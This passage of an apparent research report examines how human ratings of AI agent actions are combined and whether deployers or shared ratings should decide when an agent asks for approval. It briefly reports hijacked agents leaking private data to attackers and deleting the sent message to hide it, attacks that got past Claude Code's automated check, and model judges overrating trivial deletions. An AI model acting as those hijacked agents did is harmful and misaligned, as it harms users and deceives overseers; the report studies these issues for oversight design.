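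| Model of rater error | Labels, and each rater's record on other actions | One label, with a probability | Each action has one true label |
| Predicted distribution | All the ratings, without names | Half 2s and half 8s | The raters resemble the people who matter |
| One output per rater | Ratings linked to raters | Ten separate predictions | Each rater is consistent and has rated many actions |
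| Chosen jury | Ratings linked to raters and their characteristics | Depends on the jury | Someone can choose the right jury |

### One label for each action

Many datasets have only about three ratings per item, so the majority can depend on which three people the researchers picked. If they picked three of these ten at random, the majority would stop the action half the time. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that this can make training data inconsistent. Two nearly identical requests to share phone numbers could get opposite labels because different people rated them, and a model would then be trained to treat the requests differently based on a difference that doesn't exist.

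Averaging keeps more information than a vote, but the result depends on how much harm each rating represents. If each extra point meant twice as much harm, an 8 would be 64 times as bad as a 2. The average harm of the two would correspond to a rating of about 7, and the agent would stop.

Dawid and Skene proposed a more sophisticated approach in 1979, which estimates how often each rater makes mistakes. It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses the guess to estimate each rater's error rates. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the answers settle. If raters' errors are independent, the calculation for one action is

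odds of high stakes = prior odds × the product, over all raters, of P(their label if high stakes) / P(their label if harmless)

Suppose the five raters who would stop the action seem to be right 90% of the time, and the other five 80% of the time. Starting from even odds, the odds that the action is high stakes become (0.9/0.1)⁵ × (0.2/0.8)⁵, or about 58 to 1. The model therefore assigns this a probability of 98%, although the raters are evenly split.

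This is sensible if the raters disagree about a fact, such as whether the client already has the numbers. But if they disagree about how much privacy matters, one side wins only because its members agree with other raters slightly more often on other actions. The model also counts five people who share one mistaken assumption as five independent pieces of evidence. If each side amounted to one piece of evidence, the odds would be only 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 69%.

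### Predicting the spread of opinion

A model can instead learn to predict what share of people would choose each rating. For the phone numbers, it should predict half 2s and half 8s. A deployer could then use a rule such as "stop if at least 30% of people would rate this 6 or higher". That rule stops the action involving the phone numbers but allows one that all ten people rate 5, even though both have an average rating of 5.

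Researchers compare such models in a competition called Learning With Disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes the third edition, which scored models on how well they predicted either the distribution of labels or individual annotators' answers, and no longer against a single correct label. Two of the four datasets used rating scales.

Scales need a different measure of error from yes-or-no labels. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a paper on one of the competition's entries, explains that the competition used Manhattan distance for yes-or-no labels and Wasserstein distance for scales. Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the predicted and actual share of people choosing each answer. Wasserstein distance measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. Suppose the real ratings for the phone numbers are half 2s and half 8s.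 One model predicts half 3s and half 7s, and another predicts all 5s. Manhattan distance gives both models the worst possible score, 2, because neither predicted any 2s or 8s. Wasserstein distance gives 1 for the first prediction and 3 for the second, which better reflects how wrong they are.

However, a predicted distribution doesn't show who disagrees or why. It would be the same whether the five people who rated the action 8 were a random half of the office or the people whose numbers the agent would share.

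### A separate prediction for each rater

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built a model that predicts each rater's labels separately. It has shared layers that learn to interpret the text, followed by a small final layer for each rater. Each rater's labels train their own final layer, and everyone's labels train the shared layers. For a new item, the model predicts how every rater would label it, including those who never saw it.

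A model that predicts each rater's answer was tested on seven yes-or-no tasks, one on hate speech and six on emotions. It predicted the majority's answer as well as or better than a model trained only on majority labels. Disagreement among its predictions also matched real disagreement between raters better than standard measures of a model's confidence did. An agent could use these predictions to recognise a disputed action and ask before taking it, even if the model predicts that most raters would allow it.

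But the method needs many ratings from each person. In the hate speech dataset, 18 annotators labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each. Few users will rate thousands of agent actions, and a new user would have no final layer.

Newer work needs less data from each person. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave a language model examples of an annotator's previous answers and asked it to predict that person's next one, without retraining the model. This worked well, and combining the individual predictions also produced competitive estimates of the full distribution of annotators' answers.

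Another option is to group raters who tend to agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) found that learning from such groups gave better results than majority vote or modelling every annotator separately, and took less computing than training one model per annotator. For the phone numbers, the model might learn two points of view, each from five people's ratings. But someone with an unusual and well-founded view, like Carla, who knows about the backup, would be put in a group that doesn't share it, and the model wouldn't learn her view.

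### Choosing whose ratings count

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person who deploys a model decide whose views it should reflect. The model first learns to predict each annotator's ratings. The deployer then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. For each new item, the system repeatedly draws a jury of annotators who fit the description and averages their predicted ratings. It reports the median of these averages.

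Suppose the five people who rated the phone numbers 8 are team members, and the five who rated them 2 are managers. A jury of six team members and six managers would give an average of 5, so the action would run. Replacing one manager with a team member would raise the average to 5.5, and replacing two would raise it to 6, so the agent would stop. Gordon and colleagues' software can find the smallest change to a jury that reverses a decision, which here is those two replacements.

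In a test on offensive online comments, 18 moderators of online communities chose juries with 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset would have supplied by default. Their choices changed 14% of the decisions. The system also predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

The 14% shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better. The software also can't solve the problem of who should choose the jury.

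### Predicting what one person would share

Wu and colleagues also used their study, in which participants often shared data that a task didn't need, to predict each person's future decisions. They recruited 205 US adults online and removed two for invalid responses. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and each answered 20 questions about sharing data, drawn from 65 that covered eight areas of life, including health, travel and finance. For every piece of data, they chose "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share".

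People's choices depended on the area of life, the software asking for the data and the data itself. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment requests and 22.2% of financial ones. Within travel, they chose it 43.9% of the time for a calendar and 17.8% for cloud storage, which held documents such as passport scans. Older people were less willing to share automatically, and people who knew more about AI were more willing. Men and women differed little.

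People also disagreed much more about some types of data than others. If the answers are grouped into sharing and not sharing, two people chosen at random would disagree about account credentials roughly half the time, but about music listening history only 3% of the time.

Wu and colleagues then compared three ways to predict a person's decisions. A language model used the person's own past decisions and details such as their age and attitude to privacy. A recommendation system, like those that suggest films, used the decisions of people with similar histories. A combined model used both.

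| Prediction based on | Accuracy | Data the person would never share, but the model would | Accuracy on confident predictions | Decisions with a confident prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own history | 84.4% | 17.9% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Similar users | 83.3% | 16.7% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| Both | 85.1% | 15.2% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

Combining the two sources barely helped, and the differences in overall accuracy are about as large as the variation between test runs. The combined model would still share about one in seven of the pieces of data that the person never wanted shared. If it acted only when it was confident, people would have to make about three-quarters of the decisions themselves.

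These accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look. Wu and colleagues tested the models only on "always" and "never" answers, which made up less than half of all answers. They left out every case where the person wanted to be asked again, and those are probably the hardest to predict. People chose to share in 69.3% of the remaining cases, so a model that always shared would be right that often. With no history of a person's decisions, the combined model was right only 66.9% of the time. It was still more useful than always sharing, because it withheld most of the data that people wanted to keep private. Adding a person's decisions on one to four past requests raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

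Accuracy also varied a lot between people. The model predicted every decision correctly for 12.7% of them, but averaged only 69.7% accuracy for the fifth it predicted worst. Wu and colleagues found that people whose willingness to share varied between areas of life tended to be harder to predict. Most people also gave more consistent answers about entertainment than about finance or travel, so this kind of model may be least reliable where a mistake would do the most harm.

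### Learning when a developer wants to be asked

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) built a coding agent that learns how often to check with its user. They first surveyed 21 people who use coding agents, nearly all of them experienced programmers. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two preferred it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened.

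Hedwig describes each proposed action with 13 numbers, including the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. A simple statistical model called logistic regression combines them into the probability that the developer would approve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x))

Here x is the list of 13 numbers and w is the weight given to each. After every decision, the software adjusts the weights in proportion to its error. If it predicted a 90% chance of approval, the weights change a lot after a refusal and hardly at all after an approval. The software runs high-scoring actions without comment, runs those in the middle but lists them in a summary, and holds low-scoring ones until the developer approves them. The developer can also set fixed rules, such as never editing a certain folder, which the learned score can't override.

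In the phone number example, a system like this would learn to stop asking someone who rates the action a 2 and to keep asking someone who rates it an 8, without having to decide which of them is right.

The test of Hedwig was small and involved no real developers. Shukla and colleagues gave it 20 invented decisions by either a cautious or a permissive developer, then two programming tasks with 11 file changes. They compared it with Claude Code, which was given the same preferences in written instructions. Another language model judged which changes needed approval.

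| Developer | Changes that needed approval | Hedwig's requests | Claude Code's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 | 2, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Hedwig missed nothing for the cautious developer, but it interrupted the permissive one four times unnecessarily. Shukla and colleagues say this is deliberate, because Hedwig always checks certain changes, even for developers who trust it. Still, Hedwig made six requests to the cautious developer and four to the permissive one, a small difference given how much their preferences differed, so the test provides little evidence that it can adapt to real people.

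Another problem with learning from approvals is that people often approve actions they haven't read. In the test, Hedwig treated an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the developer wanted fewer requests. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of permission prompts, so they would typically seem to want fewer, even if they were just tired. The agent would then ask less often, and the developer would have fewer chances to correct it. Hedwig lets developers withdraw a learned permission, but they would first have to notice the problem. Recording how long someone spent on each request and giving quick approvals less weight could help.

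### Turning one decision into a rule

An assistant can also turn a single decision into a general rule. If a user lets an agent email an invoice total to the company's auditor, the rule could be "send invoice totals to the auditor", "send anything to the auditor" or "send invoice totals to anyone". All three fit the user's decision. The last two are broader, so the agent would ask for approval less often, but they are more likely to allow something the user would have refused.

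In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing such designs and tested six permission assistants in three scenarios. One assistant, as Yan describes it, turns a decision about one case into a broader rule. The tests showed that such a rule may not fit a later case. This would probably happen often with people too, since the participants who wrote rules in Yan's study often gave different answers to two examples from the same category.

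Brigham and colleagues found that user decisions can greatly improve privacy and security, and that AI help can make those decisions less demanding. No design was best in every situation. But the "users" were three simulated responders, so the results depend on how well these imitate people, particularly people who are tired of being asked.

Learned rules also need to be easy to change, because people's preferences change. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that give users their own permissions. Few let people revise their permissions later, although commercial agents usually do. Five of the 21 use context, such as the current request, to predict what a user would allow, without asking for any preferences. Such a system could treat the five people who rated the phone numbers 2 the same as the five who rated them 8.

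### Models as raters

If models could predict how people rate an action's impact, people wouldn't need to rate every new action. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested five models on the 209 phone recordings they had collected, using up to four kinds of prompt. The models had to choose minimal, moderate or significant impact, and the annotators' final label counted as the correct answer.

GPT-4 was the most accurate model, answering correctly 58.4% of the time when it had screenshots, the full list of categories, worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. With a basic prompt, it scored only 25.8%. Always answering "moderate" would have scored 49.3%, because that share of the recordings had a moderate impact, and only six of the 20 combinations of model and prompt did better.

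The models often overestimated the impact of minor actions. GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's history as significant, even though the history was empty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may be too sensitive to anything that involves deletion. An agent this sensitive would interrupt people for trivial reasons.

Today's models are far more capable, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. More recent scores are higher but come from narrower questions about what a tool can do. In Yan's 2026 evaluation on 100 unfamiliar tools, a model matched the human consensus 86.9% of the time on whether a tool affects anything outside the user's environment, and 77.8% of the time on what sensitive data it handles.

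Models can also agree closely with one another. Three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) used the seven-level severity scale for hijacked agents to grade 188 records of what an agent had done in a simulated office. In half of these, the agent had carried out a harmful action for an attacker. Krippendorff's alpha for the three models was 0.91, far higher than most of the human figures for severity. The models also matched a rule-based program's grades 86% to 97% of the time. But no people graded the records, so the study doesn't show whether the models' grades match human judgement.

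All three judges graded every chain of escalating actions L4, the level for a single action that affects an outsider. These chains belong at L6, the top of the scale. For example, an agent might send private information to an attacker and then delete the sent message to hide what it had done. Because the judges agreed, a vote among them would not have corrected the error or revealed it.

This result comes from only three records, and the instructions may have caused it. The judges had to score "the single worst outcome", which for these chains could reasonably be the message to the attacker. The scale also rates deleting an email L3, lower than sending one to an outsider, so the second step may not have been an escalation. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* concludes that the rule-based program is still necessary for finding such chains, but clearer instructions might also help.

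Rating steps one at a time is risky whether the rater is a human or a model. Turan gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then publishes the file. Each step can look harmless alone, so a system that compares each action with a threshold could approve all three. Such a system also needs to rate the sequence.

Models may be more useful for predicting where people will disagree than for replacing their ratings. In *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, Wawer and Chudziak gave the same language model five sets of priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Each version decided whether to remove or keep each of 600 online comments that people had already rated. People's ratings had an average standard deviation of about 0.77 for comments on which the versions disagreed, compared with 0.40 for those on which they agreed.

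An agent could use a similar method to find actions like sharing the phone numbers and ask a person about them, even if their average predicted severity is low. But the five versions disagreed on 446 of the 600 comments. Although Wawer and Chudziak had deliberately included many disputed comments, an agent that asked about every disagreement could still send far more requests than anyone would read carefully.

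## Should a shared rating or the deployer's own rating decide?

Even a model that predicted every rater's view perfectly couldn't determine whose view should decide when an agent must stop. One option is a consensus rating, which combines many people's judgements of an action into one and applies wherever the agent runs. The other is for each deployer to rate actions for itself.

### Two deployers and one deletion

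Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, use the same agent, and at each company it proposes to delete an old project folder. Each deletion has a 1% chance of being unwanted, and asking first costs $1 of someone's time. If the deletion is unwanted, restoring the folder from backup would cost Alder $50. Birch has no backups and would have to spend $5,000 redoing the work.

The expected loss is $0.50 for Alder and $50 for Birch. Under the ask-or-act rule, Alder's agent should delete the folder and Birch's should ask first. Both companies are right, and either would choose differently in the other's position.

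The table shows the expected cost of three rules, assuming that a person who is asked always notices an unwanted deletion.

| Rule | Alder | Birch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company uses its own rating | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Both agents ask | $1.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Neither agent asks | $0.50 | $50.00 | $50.50 |

A shared rating of "delete a project folder" has to treat the companies alike. If it makes the agent ask first at every company, it costs only 50 cents more than separate ratings. Asking everywhere would still be the better shared rule unless companies like Alder outnumbered companies like Birch by more than 98 to one.

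This low cost for a cautious shared rating may be an underestimate, because the calculation counts every request at $1 however many there are. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, so a stream of pointless requests could also cause Alder's staff to miss a serious one.

### What a deployer knows and answers for

Alder's advantage comes from a fact about its own systems, and such facts can improve a shared check too. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to find attacks that got past the automated check in Claude Code. Anthropic then strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more context about the user's environment, such as whether a code repository is public. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

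Deployers also learn which distinctions matter by using an agent. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where agents help scientists run large computations. The agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. The team added this rule after trying the system, because a file outside the project folders might control what the agent is allowed to do. A general rating for "edit a file" would not distinguish these two cases.

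Deployers' legal duties also differ. A clinic may have to keep patient records for years, while a photography club may have to delete a former member's details on request, so deleting a person's records could be illegal for the clinic but legally required for the club.

Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. If that is the deployer, it seems fair for the deployer to choose the precautions. But responsibility is often divided. In their example, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Those involved can blame one another, because the model developer could have made the agent more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have chosen not to delegate shopping.

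Deployers can also be wrong about their own circumstances. If Alder's backup doesn't work, Alder would lose $5,000, just as Birch would. Asking becomes worthwhile for Alder once the chance of a failed backup exceeds about 1%. A company that hasn't tested its backups recently could easily misjudge whether its risk is above that threshold.

People who set their own limits may not choose them carefully. In Yan's study, user-written rules gave weaker protection than having users approve each action. Anthropic found that about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt, often one broad enough to allow almost any command. Some of these users probably have little to lose and others may just be tired of prompts, but their settings don't show which users are which.

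### Harm to people outside the company

Suppose the folder at Alder contains a client's designs. Restoring Alder's own files would still cost $50, but the client would lose $2,000 because of the delay. The total expected loss is $20.50, more than the $1 cost of asking. If Alder counts only its own expected loss, which is still $0.50, the agent goes ahead without asking.

Liability can correct this by making Alder pay for the client's loss, but only if clients notice the harm, trace it to the agent and claim successfully. If one client in 50 does, Alder pays an average of $40 in compensation per unwanted deletion, which raises its expected loss from each one to $90. Asking still isn't worth $1 to Alder.

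Competition can also push deployers towards rating risk low. In the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says it gives developers broad latitude because those who restrict users too much will be less competitive. This competitive pressure protects users from needless restrictions, but it does not protect outsiders who would benefit from stricter ones. Shavit and colleagues warn that deployers in competitive markets may reduce monitoring to lower their prices.

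A shared rating would help only if the raters consider outsiders. Alder's client is no more likely to be on a panel of raters than in Alder's approval process. Some outsiders can protect themselves. Shavit and colleagues point out that the airline could have required a person's consent before selling the ticket, and a bank can similarly hold a suspicious payment. But someone whose phone number an agent forwards has no such control, so the case for a shared rating is much stronger for actions like that.

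### Few ratings and no common measure

A deployer that rates actions itself may have only one or two ratings for each action. Suppose an action's true stakes differ between deployers with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a single rating typically misses a deployer's true stakes by 2 points. A consensus of many ratings removes nearly all of the rating error but ignores the differences between deployers, so it is typically wrong by 1 point, compared with 2 points for the deployer's own single rating.

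The deployer can do better by combining them:

combined rating = w × own average + (1 − w) × consensus, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the spread of true stakes between deployers, σ is the error in one rating and n is the number of ratings the deployer has. The table uses the figures above.

| Deployer's own ratings | Weight on them | Error, consensus only | Error, own only | Error, combined |
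|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 80% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Sparse data is therefore a good reason to start from a shared rating, but not to keep using it unchanged. The formula assumes that errors are independent. If Alder wrongly believes its backups work, sixteen ratings will all contain that error.

Combining the ratings also works against unusual deployers at first. If a clinic rates deleting patient records 9 and the consensus is 5, the combined rating is 5.8, and an agent with an approval threshold of 6 would go ahead. After a second rating of 9, the combined rating would be 6.3 and the agent would stop. The clinic shouldn't have to object twice, so a deployer needs a way to override the formula when it knows why its case is different.

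Another argument for shared ratings is that they allow comparison between deployers. If Alder and Birch each use their own ratings, and Alder reports three high-stakes actions a month while Birch reports 30, an auditor can't tell whether Birch's agent is more dangerous or Birch is stricter. Shavit and colleagues want society to agree on baseline practices partly so that, after an accident, people can identify who departed from them.

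But auditors could compare companies without a shared severity rating. If two companies both record what the agent deleted, who owned it and whether anyone could restore it, an auditor can apply one scale to both sets of records. Separate ratings would also limit the damage when one rating is too low, because other companies would probably stop the harmful action and discover the problem. If they all relied on that same rating, the action would run at every company.

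### When few people would bear the harm

Suppose an employer's agent proposes to send the home addresses of all 100 employees to a gift delivery firm. Ninety-five employees rate the stakes 2 out of 10. The other five rate them 9 because they are hiding from a violent former partner or a stalker. The average is 2.35, so an agent with a threshold of 6 would send the addresses.

Asking more people would make the average more precise, but it would still be about 2.35 if 5% of the larger group were in the same position. A rule that stops an action when at least 30% of people rate it 6 or higher would also let this one through. Even if each extra point means twice as much harm, so that the five employees account for 87% of the total harm, the average harm corresponds to a rating of only 4.9.

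A consensus rating can therefore fail to reflect the views of the people who would bear most of the harm, even if every rater is honest. Treating the five high ratings as noise would be a serious mistake, because they contain the most important information about the action.

Letting the employer decide wouldn't necessarily protect employees at risk. A manager who knows about a court order might stop the agent, but employees often have good reason not to tell their managers about one. Gordon and colleagues' jury method could give more weight to people at risk, if whoever chooses the jury thinks to include them.

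It would be better for the agent to ask employees before sharing their addresses and leave out anyone who objects. This protects the five without requiring them to explain themselves or persuade the other 95. It works because the agent can share some addresses and withhold others, which isn't possible with an action like deleting a shared database.

### Mixed arrangements and their costs

The arguments for using the deployer's own rating mostly concern the deployer's circumstances and losses, while those for a shared rating mostly concern losses to other people. The decision can therefore be split between the two ratings.

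Deployers could share factual labels and each decide how much weight to give them. Alder and Birch would both record whether a deletion can be undone, by whom and for how long, and then enter their own estimates of the loss. Claude Code's check already uses some local facts like these. Before the agent uploads code, the check determines whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same upload can be routine in one place and a leak in another.

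The drawback is that someone has to keep the facts up to date. A label that was correct when Alder bought its backup service becomes dangerous when the subscription lapses. Circumstances can also change what an action does. Zhang and colleagues note that logging into a bank account from abroad may trigger extra security checks. Some labels also depend on a value judgement, such as whether a calendar notification counts as disclosing information to outsiders.

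Another arrangement sets a common minimum that deployers can tighten but not loosen. The agent asks for approval if either the common rule or the deployer's own rule requires it. An industry could write the minimum. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* proposes sets of rules for each industry that can require approval for actions such as permanently blocking a bank account or restarting a safety-critical industrial process.

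If the minimum covered project folders, it would cost Alder an extra 50 cents per deletion. More seriously, people may turn off a check that interrupts them too often. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted automated review because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass prompts. People are more likely to keep a minimum if it is short. The people who write it will disagree about severity too.

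When an action affects outsiders, the agent could follow the strictest rating. This would protect the five employees, but the rule gets stricter as more people rate, even if they are no more cautious on average. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, as in the earlier threshold example, the highest rating for an action that averages 5 would typically be 5.8 with two raters and 7.2 with ten. With enough raters, the agent would ask before sending almost any email. Counting only the ratings of people the action could affect would reduce this problem, but someone would have to identify them first.

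The agent could also ask whenever ratings diverge. With two ratings, this gives the same result as following the stricter one, because the agent goes ahead only if both would allow the action and asks otherwise. Alder would get as many requests as under the common minimum.

It would work better for the agent to ask about whatever makes the ratings differ. It could ask Alder once whether a working backup exists, then use the answer for later deletions until the backup changes. This doesn't help when people disagree about values. The agent's user may also be the wrong person to ask if somebody else would bear the harm.

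The deployer's own rating seems the better choice for losses that fall only on the deployer, with a cautious shared rating as the default until the deployer has checked the facts behind its own. For harm to outsiders, a short list of minimum protections shared by all deployers is easier to justify, because a deployer that loosened them would be weakening a protection that belongs to someone else. Many actions do both kinds of harm, and for those the agent should ask before acting if either rating requires it.

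### Who decides at present

AI companies' published rules mostly give deployers and users a good deal of control. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, updated on October 29, 2026, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). "Developers" here are the customers who build on OpenAI's models, which this report calls deployers.

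Each principle in the Spec has a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a root-level principle, while developers and users can explicitly override a user-level one. The update moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level to user level. Mowshowitz (2026) regrets this change in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, but also reports an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no practical difference. OpenAI therefore sets the default level of care about side effects, and a deployer or user can lower it with an explicit instruction. A separate root-level rule requires the model to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test.

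Within these limits, the model often judges whether the stakes are high enough to ask. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article in a German technology publication, the model should state its assumption or ask when a matter is unclear or sensitive, or when an action is costly. In one example, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. A preference inferred from earlier conversations can't override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. If a deployer requires approval for every payment, the agent therefore can't skip it just because the user usually agrees. KIberblick notes that the Spec describes intended behaviour, and that only testing can show how well the models follow it.

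Anthropic's approach is also layered. Under Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic's models should think and behave, deployers can adjust or restrict Claude's default behaviour within Anthropic's policies, and users can make further changes within the deployer's limits. Deployers can give users as much freedom as they have themselves, but no more. By accepting Anthropic's usage policies, deployers take responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms.

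Claude should be more careful about instructions that loosen its defaults than about those that make it more cautious. This resembles a shared minimum, except that deployers can loosen many of the defaults. Third parties, who are neither deployers nor users, have no authority over Claude, but it should still consider their interests. For example, if Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them. These third parties therefore depend on Claude's judgement of how an action would affect them.

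Claude Code implements some of these choices. In auto mode, an automated check applies Anthropic's default definition of high stakes and aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. The user's narrower permission rules still apply before the check evaluates an action, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let an agent run almost anything.

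Auto mode also has fixed denials. The check should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. Organisations can add more fixed denials for all their users. These denials apply only within auto mode, so a user can get around them by leaving that mode or running the command personally. An organisation's administrators can set a default mode for everyone or turn auto mode off.

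Other products let different parties decide. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* reports that the coding tool Cursor estimates an action's risk and asks for approval above a threshold, while GitHub's Copilot command-line tool lets users list which tools to allow or deny. Microsoft's Agent Framework can let the agent refer a decision to a person when its confidence is low. A user could move the same task from one product to another and get different approval requests, even if their view of the actions hadn't changed.

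The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, mostly classifies systems by their use, such as screening job applicants, rather than by individual actions. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds these measures into the system, identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. For most systems, this leaves the provider and deployer to work out which actions need approval.

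Article 14 sets a specific check for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The legislators decided for themselves that this action was high stakes, so a deployer that considers one reviewer enough still needs two unless an exception applies.
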